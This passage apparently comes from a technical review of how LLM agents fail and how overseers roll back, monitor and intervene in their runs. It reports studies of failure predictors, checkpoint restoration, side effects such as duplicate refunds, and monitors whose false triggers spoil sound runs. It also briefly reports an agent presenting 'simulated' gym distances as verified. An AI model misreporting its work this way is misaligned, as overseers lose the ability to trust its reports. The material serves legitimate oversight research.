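A separate check for contradictions seems to place the error at the end of the run instead. In 27 of 112 failed runs, the itinerary contradicted something the agent had looked up. In all 27, the agent had found the correct value earlier and first wrote the wrong one while assembling the final plan. Zhang and colleagues explain both results by proposing that the error becomes unavoidable several steps before it appears.

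"Unavoidable" is too strong for those 27 runs, because the correct value was still in the history when the agent wrote the wrong one. Results from their own system suggest that a late correction can work. The system has the agent check its answer against every requirement before finishing, and removing this check lowered the average score by 13.3 points, more than removing any other part.

The lock-in test is also less precise than a prefix-value curve. If only one continuation starts from each step, a lucky success can move the apparent lock-in point much later. If continuations from ten late steps each have a 10% chance of succeeding, at least one succeeds 65% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that a test with one continuation per step came within one step of the majority result in only 63% of cases. The test may also use a different model to finish the task, and it then measures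 that model's chance of success instead of the original agent's.

### Drifting away from the usual tools

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, argues that agents fail through gradual drift rather than an early mistake. The evidence comes from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using tools such as calendars, databases and web shops. Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the differences. The comparison used 488 model-task pairs that had both successful and failed runs and were otherwise usable.

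For each task, Lee collected the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of distinct tools in the run and the set combined. If the set contains A, B and C, and a run uses A, B and D, its adherence is 2/4.

Successful runs ended with slightly higher adherence than failed ones, but the gap appeared late. It was −0.002 after a tenth of the run, 0.011 after a quarter, 0.012 halfway through, 0.015 after three quarters and 0.039 at the end. Only the last two gaps were statistically distinguishable from zero, and the 0.015 gap only barely. The choice of first tool did not predict success, and runs that left the usual set earlier were no more likely to fail.

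Lee also found that departures cluster. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too, compared with an overall rate of 18.1%. Lee describes this as self-reinforcing drift, similar to an urn model.

However, the effect is too small to keep growing by itself. If each call depends only on the one before, an unusual call raises the probability of another by about 5 percentage points two calls later and 1 point three calls later, and leads to about 0.3 further unusual calls on average. In an urn with strong feedback, by contrast, the effect of an early draw grows. Neighboring calls may also share a cause, such as a subtask that needs the same unusual tool several times.

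### Why one measure moves early and another late

Lee's result doesn't conflict with the prefix-value curves, because adherence and the chance of success are different quantities. The coding agent went wrong at step 6 with an ordinary file search. Lee's measure counts only the names of tools, so it can't distinguish that search from one in the right part of the code. For an agent that does everything through a command line, adherence would be the same in every run.

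Adherence also can't differ much early in a run, because Toolathlon tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls, and a tenth of the way through a typical run the agent has used only one or two tools. A wrong idea formed by then may not affect which tools the agent chooses until its first approach fails and it starts improvising.

Lee's example could support either account. In a task about a GitHub milestone, the successful run finished in six calls. The failed run made the same first five calls, then fetched a page in a different format and made 32 more unusual calls without writing the required file. The runs diverged at the sixth call, about 16% of the way through the failed run's roughly 38 calls. Comparing runs at the same fraction of their length hides this, since the halfway point is call 3 in one run and call 19 in the other. Nobody measured the agent's chance of success along the failed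 run, so the sixth call may or may not have been decisive.

In both studies, a single wrong step was not the usual cause of a loss. Thirty of the main agent's 47 losses were gradual, though even these often had their largest drop early.

A third kind of evidence concerns how much a monitor can infer from the record of an unfinished run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that many failure predictors look accurate because they recognize hard tasks. In their example, an agent solves one Django task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor given only these rates ranks failures above successes quite well across the 20 runs, but it can't identify which attempts at either task will fail.

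They therefore tested predictors on pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, one successful and one failed. The score is the probability that a predictor assigns the failed run the higher risk, so guessing scores 0.5. On 80,036 coding runs by older Llama 3 models, predictors based on features such as message length, repetition and error words scored 0.517 after two turns and 0.653 after twenty. On 67,074 runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder, the same predictors stayed at about 0.50 throughout the first twenty turns. Predictors based on the model's hidden states were also weak early in a run.

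*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of early reward prediction for coding agents, suggests one reason. The first 10 or 20 steps often contain only exploration. Agents that fail may well open the right files, so even someone who has the correct patch can tell little about the outcome from the list of files an agent has read.

A trajectory can therefore lose value early and show signs of it only later. Shen and colleagues found the early drops by running hundreds of continuations, which gave them information that a reader of the history doesn't have. In a live run, the overseer may see nothing wrong at the step where most of the value is lost. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested mostly simple features, so better predictors might find signs that theirs missed.

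### Failed runs and a shrinking budget

All of the prefix-value curves come from failed runs. A failed run must lose all of its starting value at some point, so only the position and shape of the drop are informative. Suppose 100 billing agents adopt the wrong diagnosis at step 6 and their prefix value falls to 0.15. About 15 of them will still succeed, and a study of failed runs leaves those 15 out. The value of 0.15 is still right, because it counts continuations that succeed. But losses look more final than they are in a collection of such curves, such as the main agent's 47, which showed only two clear recoveries.

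The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Shen and colleagues left out the 28 tasks that the main agent never solved, where the outcome may have been settled before the first step. In two of the included runs, the search certified step 0 as the point of no return. The agent had solved each of those tasks in two of its eight original attempts, and in hindsight those successes look like luck.

The step limit also affects the curves. A continuation from step 70 has only 30 steps left, so the prefix value can fall because the agent has too few steps to finish, even if its reasoning is sound. Of the main agent's continuations, 31% used up all their steps. The rate was 6% for continuations of runs that had originally finished within the limit and 62% for continuations of runs that had not.

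As a check, Shen and colleagues repeated the first stage of the search on ten runs of each agent, giving every continuation the full 100 steps. For the main agent, the largest drop moved later in four runs, including two where it moved to the last step. One of the four was the run with the harmless file search, where the largest drop moved from step 6 to step 41. This may be chance, since the check used only eight continuations per point and one lucky success could have produced the change.

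For the second agent, the largest drop moved later in all ten runs, in one case from step 6 to step 100. More than half of this agent's continuations had run out of steps, so many of its early losses are better described as a lack of time to recover than as the absence of any way to recover. The shrinking budget is still the right condition for an overseer who can't extend the run, but if more steps can be allowed, they may raise the prefix value without changing anything the agent has already done.

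The step limit does not explain the mismatch between the readers' labels and the measured drops. Among the main agent's runs that finished within the limit, 60 of the 98 labels from the four OpenAI models still fell on steps with no measured drop.

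## Going back to an earlier point and restoring the environment

An agent can lose most of its chance of success long before a step is flagged, so an overseer may have to go back much further than that step. How well this works depends on what the overseer restores and what the agent remembers of the failed attempt.

### The steps of a rollback

1. Choose a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the history and the files at an earlier point. In the billing case, this is the one just before step 6.
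2. Cut the history there, so the model no longer reads the wrong diagnosis.
3. Restore the files and other local state. This removes the edit to the tax code and brings the test back.
4. Decide what the agent should know about the abandoned attempt, for example that changing the tax code did not make the test pass.
5. Let the agent continue.

*AgentRewind* takes a snapshot of the agent's working folder after every model call and tool call. It gives the agent one tool that lists up to 80 checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each, and another that returns to a chosen checkpoint with a note the agent writes for its earlier self. The software then restores the files and uses its log to restore the history up to that checkpoint. It does not rerun the earlier commands, so an email sent before the checkpoint is not sent again.

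In two of the simulations in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, the software can restore a checkpoint by resetting the environment and repeating the actions taken before the checkpoint. Repeating them is harmless in a simulated household, but with a real mail server it would resend any email sent before the checkpoint.

Rolling back also requires choosing a checkpoint. *AgentRewind* leaves this choice to the agent, which may misjudge where its error occurred. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* uses a method called rollback-induced reflection, in which the agent can only request a rollback. A separate call to the same model reviews the run and decides whether to go back. This review happens when the agent requests a rollback or after four to eight steps without a review. Further calls pick a range of steps that probably contains the error, and then the latest checkpoint in that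 range from which the agent would no longer face the same obstacle.

The choice of checkpoint made a difference on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. With Qwen3.8-27B, the agent succeeded on 79.7% of 271 tasks when the checkpoint was chosen in two stages, 72.0% when it was chosen in one stage, 71.6% when the agent always returned to the start, and 75.6% when it kept the lessons without any rollback. A badly placed rollback may therefore be worse than none, although the four-point gap is only about 11 tasks. With the weaker Qwen3-14B, all four versions were within three points of each other.

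### Two continuations from the same failure

The best evidence that rollback can rescue a failing run comes from a paired comparison in *AgentRewind*. Each task was an engineering assignment with a list of 5 to 12 requirements hidden from the agent. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program showed it the first requirement it had not met. The run ended if five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement.

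The researchers took 50 runs that had ended this way and made two copies of each, with the same history and files. In both copies, they told the agent, GPT-5.4, that it had failed repeatedly and asked it to try something different, but the agent could roll back in only one of them.

The agent completed the task in 4 of the 50 copies (8%) without rollback and 15 of the 50 (30%) with it. Average progress through the list of requirements rose by 5.1 percentage points without rollback and 12.2 points with it.

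Both copies started from the same state, so neither task difficulty nor earlier luck can explain the gap. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time if rollback made no difference, even assuming that no run recovered in both copies. But GPT-5.4 fails about 31 of the benchmark's 82 tasks each time through, so the 50 runs probably include some tasks more than once, which makes the evidence a little weaker than it looks.

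These runs succeeded 8% of the time, below the 0.10 threshold used in the billing case, so on average they were committed to failure. Rollback raised the success rate to 30%, but most runs still failed.

The tasks also suit rollback because they involve ordinary operations that the same tools can't undo, such as dropping a database column or overwriting a source file. In one task, the agent had to repair a library for reading astronomy files and build a catalog, while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six.

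Without rollback, the agent later made new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals, and it met 9 of 10 requirements. An agent that started over after every failure got the original files back but lost its finished repairs each time. It met 8 requirements after 26 restarts. The agent with rollback returned to the point just before it ran the catalog program. Returning there restored the files and kept the repairs, and the agent met all 10 requirements.

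Across all 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time without rollback, 78.0% when it restarted with notes on its failures, and 87.8% with rollback. GPT-5.4 mini showed the same order, at 33.7%, 43.1% and 51.2%, but for that model the advantage of rollback over restarting was not statistically reliable.

### When only part of the state goes back

*AgentRewind* also tested rollbacks that left out one component. The table compares them with the full version and with no rollback, all with GPT-5.4.

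| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full rollback with a note | 87.8% |
| Files go back, but the whole history stays | 65.9% |
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| History and files go back, but there is no note | 51.2% |
| History goes back, but the files stay as they are | 43.9% |

Two of the partial rollbacks did worse than no rollback. The worst one cut the history but did not restore the files. In the billing case, this would return the agent to step 5 with a history in which it has not touched the tax code, although its edit from step 20 is still on disk. It would then have to debug a program that differs from the one shown in its history.

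Keeping the old history lowered performance by about 22 points compared with a full rollback, even though the files were clean and the agent had its note. This suggests that the text of a failed attempt can make an agent do worse even after the attempt's effects on the files are gone. However, the old history also describes edits that no longer exist, so some of the drop may come from confusion about the files rather than attachment to the old plan.

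Even a full rollback does not restore everything. The snapshots in *AgentRewind* leave out files that hold secrets, and the software can't restore programs running outside the working folder. If the working folder is itself a code repository, the rollback restores the files but not the record of the agent's commits, so the two no longer match. This affected only 2 of the 82 tasks.

### What to remember from the failed attempt

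Removing the note lowered success to 51.2%, probably because an agent that remembers nothing may repeat its mistake. But if the agent remembers too much, it may return to the reasoning that the rollback was meant to remove.

*Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from remembering too much. Its method, ReTRAIL, trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to go back to earlier states and write a short lesson from each abandoned branch. In training, the reward for a lesson depends on how much further the agent gets on its next branch than on the abandoned one, starting from the same state.

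The model was tested on Minesweeper and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck. The short lessons were then replaced with the raw record of the failed branch.

| What the agent keeps | Minesweeper, one attempt | Minesweeper, up to three | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short lesson | 63.5% | 95.3% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| The raw failed branch | 61.8% | 69.7% | 86.0% | 87.2% |

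Using the raw record instead of short lessons lowered scores almost entirely after the first attempt. Two more attempts at Minesweeper added 31.8 points with short lessons but only 7.9 with the raw record.

Minesweeper may make this kind of learning look more useful than it would be elsewhere, because an agent that hits a mine learns where the mine is and can go back and avoid it. Outside a game, the harm would already have happened by the time the agent went back.

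A model may need to learn when going back is worthwhile, because having the option was not enough by itself. When Ye and colleagues let a model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, go back, its single-attempt success rate on Minesweeper fell from 54.6% to 51.6%. With the same option, the ReTRAIL model's rate rose from 58.8% to 63.5%.

A short lesson can also be wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* describes a run in ALFWorld where the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel first. The agent can hold only one object, so every later attempt to pick up anything, including the right cloth, returned "Nothing happens."

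The reviewing model did not identify that the agent's hand was full. It attributed the problem to the sink and the objects, and its notes eventually listed the right cloth as something the agent could not pick up. The first two rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was still holding the towel. The fourth returned to the start, when its hand was empty, but the agent immediately picked up the towel again and used all 100 steps without finishing the task.

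In that run, the fourth rollback restored the right state, but the notes still steered the agent away from the cloth. The notes may not be the whole explanation, because the agent had also picked up the towel at the start of its first attempt, when it had no notes. The model may tend to confuse the towel with the cloth, and rolling back would not change that.

Rollback-induced reflection has rules meant to prevent misleading notes. The model must state the conditions under which something failed, and must not claim that something is impossible everywhere or describe the state of an abandoned branch as the present one. "Could not pick up the cloth while holding the towel" would have been a useful note, but to write it the model must first notice that it is holding the towel.

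Sometimes a rollback works even though the agent has drawn the wrong lesson from its failure. In a ScienceWorld run, the agent tried to pick up a battery that was in another room. The simulation returned "No known action matches that input", so the agent blamed the wording of the command and recorded that explanation in its notes. A rollback happened to put the agent back in the room with the battery, where the same command worked.

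On average, restoring the state and keeping lessons worked best together. With DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, the agent succeeded 67.9% of the time when it did neither, 70.5% when it only kept lessons, 69.4% when it only restored the state and 76.8% when it did both.

### Recovery from a verified state

An agent's task is easier if a reliable check identifies which part of its work is sound. *REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) studied this with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The model writes a program that prints a complete list of moves. A checker plays the moves until it finds an illegal one, and the model gets one more call to plan the rest from the last valid position.

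To test recovery separately from planning, Mazaheri took 550 puzzles, played about the first third of a correct solution to each, made one random wrong move, and handed it to the model.

| What the model receives | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The current position and an error message | 20.7% | 3.1% |
| The last valid position, recent moves, legal moves and the error; it continues from there | 80.7% | 59.6% |
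| The same information, but it starts the puzzle again | 82.4% | 94.5% |
| A checker that accepts or rejects one move at a time | 13.1% | 4.5% |

For Gemini, information from the verified checkpoint raised recovery from 20.7% to 80.7%. Both models did at least as well when they started from the beginning with the same information, and GPT-5.4-mini did much better. Mazaheri concludes that the information matters more than where the model resumes. The last row supports this, since a checker that only blocked wrong moves helped very little.

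The test also does not cover commitment. The wrong move was random and the model had not generated any of the earlier moves, so the model had no previous reasoning to stay consistent with or repeat.

When the models had to recover from their own failed plans, the benefit was less consistent. On 112 puzzles where Gemini's initial plans had failed, it solved 17.9% by continuing from the checkpoint and 3.6% with a fresh attempt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two methods were about equal, at 12.6% and 13.6%. GPT-5.4-mini solved none by continuing from the checkpoint and 8.4% with a fresh attempt.

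A puzzle checker can also identify the first illegal move with certainty. But the billing agent's diagnosis at step 6 breaks no rule, and every command the agent runs afterward may be valid, so a similar checker would find no error before the deleted test.

### Faults that a restore would bring back

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems that mostly answered research questions. They estimated that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and they expected the fault to recur after a restore. In the other 4, the fault had spread to shared state that a local restore would not reach.

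A language model made these judgments from the written records, and nobody restored the runs to test them. The figure of 56 also combines different situations. If one agent passes a garbled task description to another, restoring the second agent will not correct the description. But if an agent made a bad plan by itself, it might make a better one after being restored to an earlier point, unless the model is very likely to produce the same plan again.

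In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. No response in any run fully removed the faulty state.

In 32 of the 68 runs, this evidence was already in the history when the fault occurred, so a rollback would keep it, but the agent had overlooked it once. In the other 36, it appeared only afterward, so going back to before the fault would remove it, and the agent would lose the best reason to change its mind unless the note preserved it. In the billing case, the most useful thing to carry back from step 30 is the result of the test that still failed after the tax code changed.

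A checkpoint also doesn't indicate when to use it. The model listed checkpoints in only 1 run as a safeguard that would both have detected the fault and been able to reach it. In 70 runs it listed an independent judge who reads the unused evidence, and in 64 it listed a clear agreement on the task at the start.

### Effects outside the agent's own state

*AgentRewind* can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so an overseer needs other ways to deal with their effects. These include reversal, which puts things back as they were; compensation, a new action that makes up for some of the harm; and prevention, which stops the action before it takes effect.

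| Effect | Reversal | Compensation | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed local file | Restore the snapshot | Repair the file by hand | Have the agent work on a copy |
| Sent message | Usually none | Send a correction | Hold the message for approval |
| Payment | Cancel it before it settles | Ask for a refund | Set a limit or require approval |
| Disclosed password | None | Replace the password | Keep it out of the agent's reach |
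| Deleted remote data | Restore a backup, if there is one | Collect the data again | Withhold permission to delete |

The difference is clearest with disclosed data. One task in *AgentRewind* involves passwords and keys that somebody had saved in a code repository. The agent has to remove every copy and list the values so that a person can replace them. Anyone who has read a password still knows it after the copies are deleted, but that knowledge is useless once the password is replaced.

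In the same assignment, a cleanup can cause a new loss. Some of a team's unfinished work survives in the repository only as commits that no branch points to. Removing the passwords involves purging such commits, so an agent that does this before rescuing the work permanently deletes it from the repository. The work can then be recovered only if someone had already made a copy.

Prevention can also lower an agent's success rate. *AgentRewind* tested a small monitor model that reviewed every action before it ran and blocked those it classified as unsafe. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, although GPT-5.4 mini's rose slightly, from 33.7% to 36.2%. An overseer can reduce this loss by reviewing only irreversible actions.

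Rollback can also cause the agent to repeat an action. Suppose an agent refunds a customer €40 at step 12 and then goes back to step 10. The refund is no longer in its history, so it may issue another. Ordinary software guards against this by attaching a key to each request, and the payment service ignores a second request with the same key.

Wang and colleagues explain why this protection can fail with an agent. Ordinary software repeats the same request, but a language model writes a new one. The second refund request might have a different amount, such as €39.50, or a different reason. If the software calculates the key from the request's content, the key will change and the service will pay again. A key based on the order number and the purpose of the refund would be safer, because it stays the same however the agent words the request.

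The log in *AgentRewind* prevents repetition only of steps before the checkpoint, because the agent carries out everything after the checkpoint afresh. Its notes could warn the agent about the refund, but only if the agent remembers to write that down. The notes in rollback-induced reflection might mislead the agent, because they describe earlier achievements as undone by the rollback. That is true of a moved object in a simulated household but not of a refund.

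The available studies provide little evidence of how often this happens. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no action touched a shared or outside system. They also note that agent software often keeps no record of which effects have already reached such systems. This record would have to be stored outside the history so that a rollback couldn't erase it, and the agent would have to check it before sending, paying or deleting anything again.

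## Deciding whether and when to intervene

An overseer has to decide whether to intervene before knowing how the run will end. Intervening in a run that would have succeeded anyway is a false trigger, and it can spoil that run even if the same correction would rescue a failing one. Even an accurate monitor can cause so many false triggers that the agent would do better without intervention.

### Rescued runs and spoiled runs

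Suppose a share f of an agent's runs would fail without intervention. The monitor catches a share d of these, and the correction rescues each one it catches with probability r. The monitor also triggers in a share a of the runs that would have succeeded, and the correction spoils each of those with probability h. The success rate then changes by

net gain = f·d·r − (1 − f)·a·h.

The table uses invented values: d = 0.7, r = 0.2, a = 0.2 and h = 0.3.

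| Runs that would fail | Rescued | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0% | 3.0% | +4.0 points |
| 30% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 5.4% | −4.0 points |
| 1% | 0.14% | 5.94% | −5.8 points |

The monitor and the correction are the same in every row, so a policy that helps when an agent fails often can become harmful once the agent improves. At a failure rate of 10%, the policy would break even only if the monitor triggered in about 5% of sound runs instead of 20%.

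Correcting a single flagged run that would fail with probability q is worthwhile if q·r > (1 − q)·h, or equivalently, if q > h/(r + h). With these values, the overseer should be at least 60% sure that the run would fail before correcting it.

The calculations so far give a rescued task the same weight as a spoiled one. But suppose the failures in the last row are runs in which the agent destroys a customer's only copy of some data. The policy spoils about 42 sound runs for every such loss it prevents (5.94/0.14), so it breaks even when one loss is as bad as 42 spoiled tasks. Many overseers would consider the loss far worse than that and intervene, even though the success rate falls by almost six points. If a loss is weighted as 42 spoiled tasks, a 3% chance of it is enough to justify intervening in a run.

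The overseer could also stop every flagged run. This spoils every sound run that is flagged but prevents every harm the monitor catches in time, so r and h both become 1. The break-even weight then falls to about 28. A correction that rescues only one run in five is a poor choice when stopping would prevent the harm.

### An accurate monitor that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off on three agents. They trained a small language model to predict failure from an agent's steps. On new tasks, it gave an example from a failed run a higher risk than one from a successful run 94% of the time.

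When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the software either undid the latest action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could do this up to three times per run. The researchers tested each correction with raw and with recalibrated risk scores, for four versions in total. The table shows success without intervention, then success with the best of the four versions.

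| Agent | HotPotQA (research questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Even the best version never helped on the first two benchmarks. It helped a little on ALFWorld, where the agents failed more than 80% of the time, but only Qwen's gain was too large to explain by chance.

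On one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly without intervention. Intervention turned 7 of the 42 failures into successes but 11 of the 58 successes into failures, so d·r was 0.17 and a·h was 0.19. At these rates, intervention raises accuracy only if the agent fails more than 53% of the time.

Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because two ordinary runs of the same agent also differ. Choosing the better of two complete runs would have raised Qwen's success rate from 57% to 68%. If each run succeeds 57% of the time, one must succeed where the other fails on about 22 questions in 100, which is more than the 18 that changed here. But chance can't explain MiniMax's collapse, because random variation should turn failures into successes about as often as the reverse.

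Repeated interventions often kept MiniMax from answering, and the share of its HotPotQA runs without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Qwen sometimes had the same problem. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, it had the answer immediately, but the monitor intervened, so it started a search. The search triggered another intervention, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering.

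In every spoiled run that Vasudev and colleagues examined, the agent would have finished correctly within its first two steps. They recommend not intervening during those steps. On HotPotQA with Qwen, a version that allowed interventions only after step 5 reached 53.0%, close to the trained monitor's 54.0% at its best threshold. At the standard threshold, the monitor reached 51.0%, compared with 49.0% for intervening at random steps at the same rate.

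Better prediction would not have helped much either. A perfect monitor has d = 1 and a = 0, so the formula reduces to f·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this maximum gain on HotPotQA by counting only the interventions in runs that had failed without them. The gain was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax, so the correction rescued only 11% to 18% of failures. Choosing the better of two complete runs would have gained 6.7 to 11 points, but only with a perfect judge of finished answers.

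This ceiling applies to two simple corrections, a second try and a generic warning. In *ReplayRCA*, a single well-chosen replacement action raised the success rate of failed runs by 32 to 51 points. An overseer with weak corrections may therefore gain more from improving the corrections than from improving the monitor.

Vasudev and colleagues advise running a pilot of about 50 tasks with and without intervention to estimate the rates. In their ALFWorld pilot, Qwen failed 89% of the time, above the break-even point of 82%, so they predicted a gain, and the full test showed a small one. But an agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes only five or six of 50 tasks, so the estimated share of successes that intervention spoils is very uncertain. Their pooled counts for the other benchmarks also don't fit the main results. For GLM, they list 58 rescued runs and 13 spoiled ones, although its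 success rate did not rise on either benchmark.

### Equal risk, unequal benefit

A monitor that predicts failure estimates what will happen if the agent continues. To decide whether to intervene, the overseer also needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. Lin and colleagues call the difference the intervention advantage:

advantage = expected utility after intervening − expected utility after continuing.

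If utility is just success, the second term is the prefix value. Suppose the billing agent's prefix value is 0.05. A monitor of failure risk gives the run the same score whatever the cause, but the effect of intervening depends on the cause. If the agent has the wrong diagnosis, a message telling it to check the rounding function might raise the value to 0.50. If it has destroyed records it needs, the same message will achieve nothing.

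Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how common such pairs are. They returned small agents in ALFWorld to the same point several times and tried three options: continuing, handing the task to an expert program, and giving up. Utility was the result minus penalties for the intervention and for each further step, with giving up worth zero. At points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% and giving up at 48%.

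Making the risk score more accurate does not solve this problem. One standard adjustment cut the average error in a confidence score's probabilities from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the score were no better. The adjustment changes the scores but not how they rank the runs, so a cutoff can only divide the runs in the same ways as before.

Zhang and colleagues trained the monitor on the utility of handing over instead of on failure labels, keeping the inputs and learning method the same. This cut the average utility lost by not choosing the best option from 0.51 to 0.09.

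They then tested a monitor trained on such results on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when the monitor triggered a handover. This monitor handed over less often than one that estimated failure risk (35% of runs against 48%), and more runs succeeded (45% against 37%). The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was only to have the same model check its answer and try again.

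*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that higher model uncertainty is associated with a larger benefit from intervening in some model families and a smaller benefit in others. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, one method that intervened in the wrong cases cost 16 times as much as running the agent alone and lowered its success rate from 37.0% to 32.2%.

### Intervening at every step

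Studies of monitors usually test interventions only at the steps a monitor selects, so they can't show whether intervening at another step would have been better. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested interventions at every step except the last in 1,864 runs of two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps.

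At each step, they replayed the run up to that point, added one message to the history and let the agent finish. They tested four kinds of message:

- The agent's own model reflects on how the current state relates to the goal.
- A critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and proposes a corrected next action.
- A stronger model writes the next action.
- An adviser reads the run, together with a note on the agent's typical mistakes, and suggests what to do next.

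This took about 82,000 continuations. For each one, Li and colleagues recorded the change in the final score in what they call a stepwise outcome table:

Δ = score with the message − score of the original run.

Runs that had already succeeded can only stay the same or get worse, so they provide an estimate of h. On AppWorld, a message at a random step lowered the success rate of these runs by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of message. Part of this drop may come from rerunning the rest of the task, which can turn a success into a failure even without a message.

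Li and colleagues then tested whether the model's uncertainty could be used to decide when to intervene. They calculated 14 uncertainty measures at every step, such as how evenly the model spread probability over possible next words. A classifier using all 14 gave a failed AppWorld run a higher risk than a successful one 73% of the time for Gemma and 71% for Qwen.

The measures that best detected a failing run were not the best at finding the step where a message would help. Across the 14 measures, the correlation between the rankings on these two tasks was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. The most consistent guide to the right step was the probability the model assigned to its own step being correct. This probability was among the weakest detectors of failure for Gemma, and for Qwen its relationship to failure was the reverse of what was expected. It was still a poor guide to the right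 step, with a median correlation of only 0.15 between its ranking of a run's steps and the actual benefit of a message from the adviser at each step.

Looking for the first mistake did not reliably show when to intervene either. In runs that a message could rescue, the first error marked by a judge was usually in the last third of the run, but messages helped most in the middle. Messages also helped less after steps judged incorrect than after steps judged correct. This fits the finding that steps readers marked as mistakes rarely coincided with a large drop in prefix value.

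The best step also depends on the kind of message. The four kinds were moderately consistent in which runs they could rescue, but the rankings of steps within a run correlated at only 0.02 to 0.19 between kinds. An overseer therefore can't assume that the best step for a critic is also the best step for a stronger model.

### A limit on false triggers

Li and colleagues used their table to train a monitor that estimates Δ directly from the uncertainty measures and can be used on a finished run.

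1. Estimate the benefit of a message from the adviser at each step.
2. Find the step with the highest estimate.
3. If that estimate reaches a threshold θ, go back to that step and add the message. Otherwise, accept the run as it is.

In a live run, the monitor adds the message at the first step whose estimate reaches θ.

The threshold θ limits a, the share of successful runs that the monitor disturbs. If the training data contain 100 successful runs and the limit is 10%, the researchers take the highest estimate in each run and set θ so that only ten runs reach it. Each run's estimates come from models that were not trained on that run. For each setting, the researchers choose whichever limit of 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% gives the best results in training. The share of successful new runs that the monitor disturbs can still exceed the limit.

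| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | Correction after the run | Correction during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5% | 66.5% | 66.6% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5% | 85.2% | 82.6% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5% | 78.4% | 71.1% |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7% | 72.3% | 72.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5% | 67.1% | 65.6% |

Scores rose in all 12 settings, by an average of 7.8 points. Raising the limit to 100% reduced the gain in nine settings. On AppWorld, intervening once in every run lowered Qwen's success rate by 9.9 points.

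Some of the improvement came from running part of the task again. As a control, Li and colleagues returned to the same steps and let the agent continue without a message. In the version that corrects finished runs, rerunning alone accounted for more than half of Gemma's 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld and about a third of Qwen's 25.9-point gain. On AppWorld, it accounted for none of Gemma's gain. For Qwen's live runs on AppWorld, the message added nothing.

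They also trained a monitor to choose which step to return to, without adding any message. On finished ALFWorld runs, this raised success by 4.6 points for Gemma and 9.4 for Qwen. Resampling can help like this if the monitor selects mostly failing runs.

The method takes a lot of work to set up, because someone has to collect a new table of outcomes for each agent, type of task and kind of message. It also needs the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which many commercial models do not provide.

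Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, propose a stopping rule with a proved limit on false triggers. Their monitor learns simple conditions, such as "the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails". Because sound runs occasionally meet such a condition too, the monitor accumulates evidence over several steps. The evidence E starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

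exp(λX)/(1 − p₀ + p₀·exp(λ)),

where X is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, p₀ is the rate at which it holds in sound runs, and λ sets how strongly each step counts. The monitor intervenes when E reaches 1/α.

For example, let p₀ = 0.2, exp(λ) = 4 and α = 0.1. A step that meets the condition multiplies E by 2.5, and any other step multiplies it by 0.625. Three steps in a row that meet the condition raise E to about 15.6, which is above the threshold of 10.

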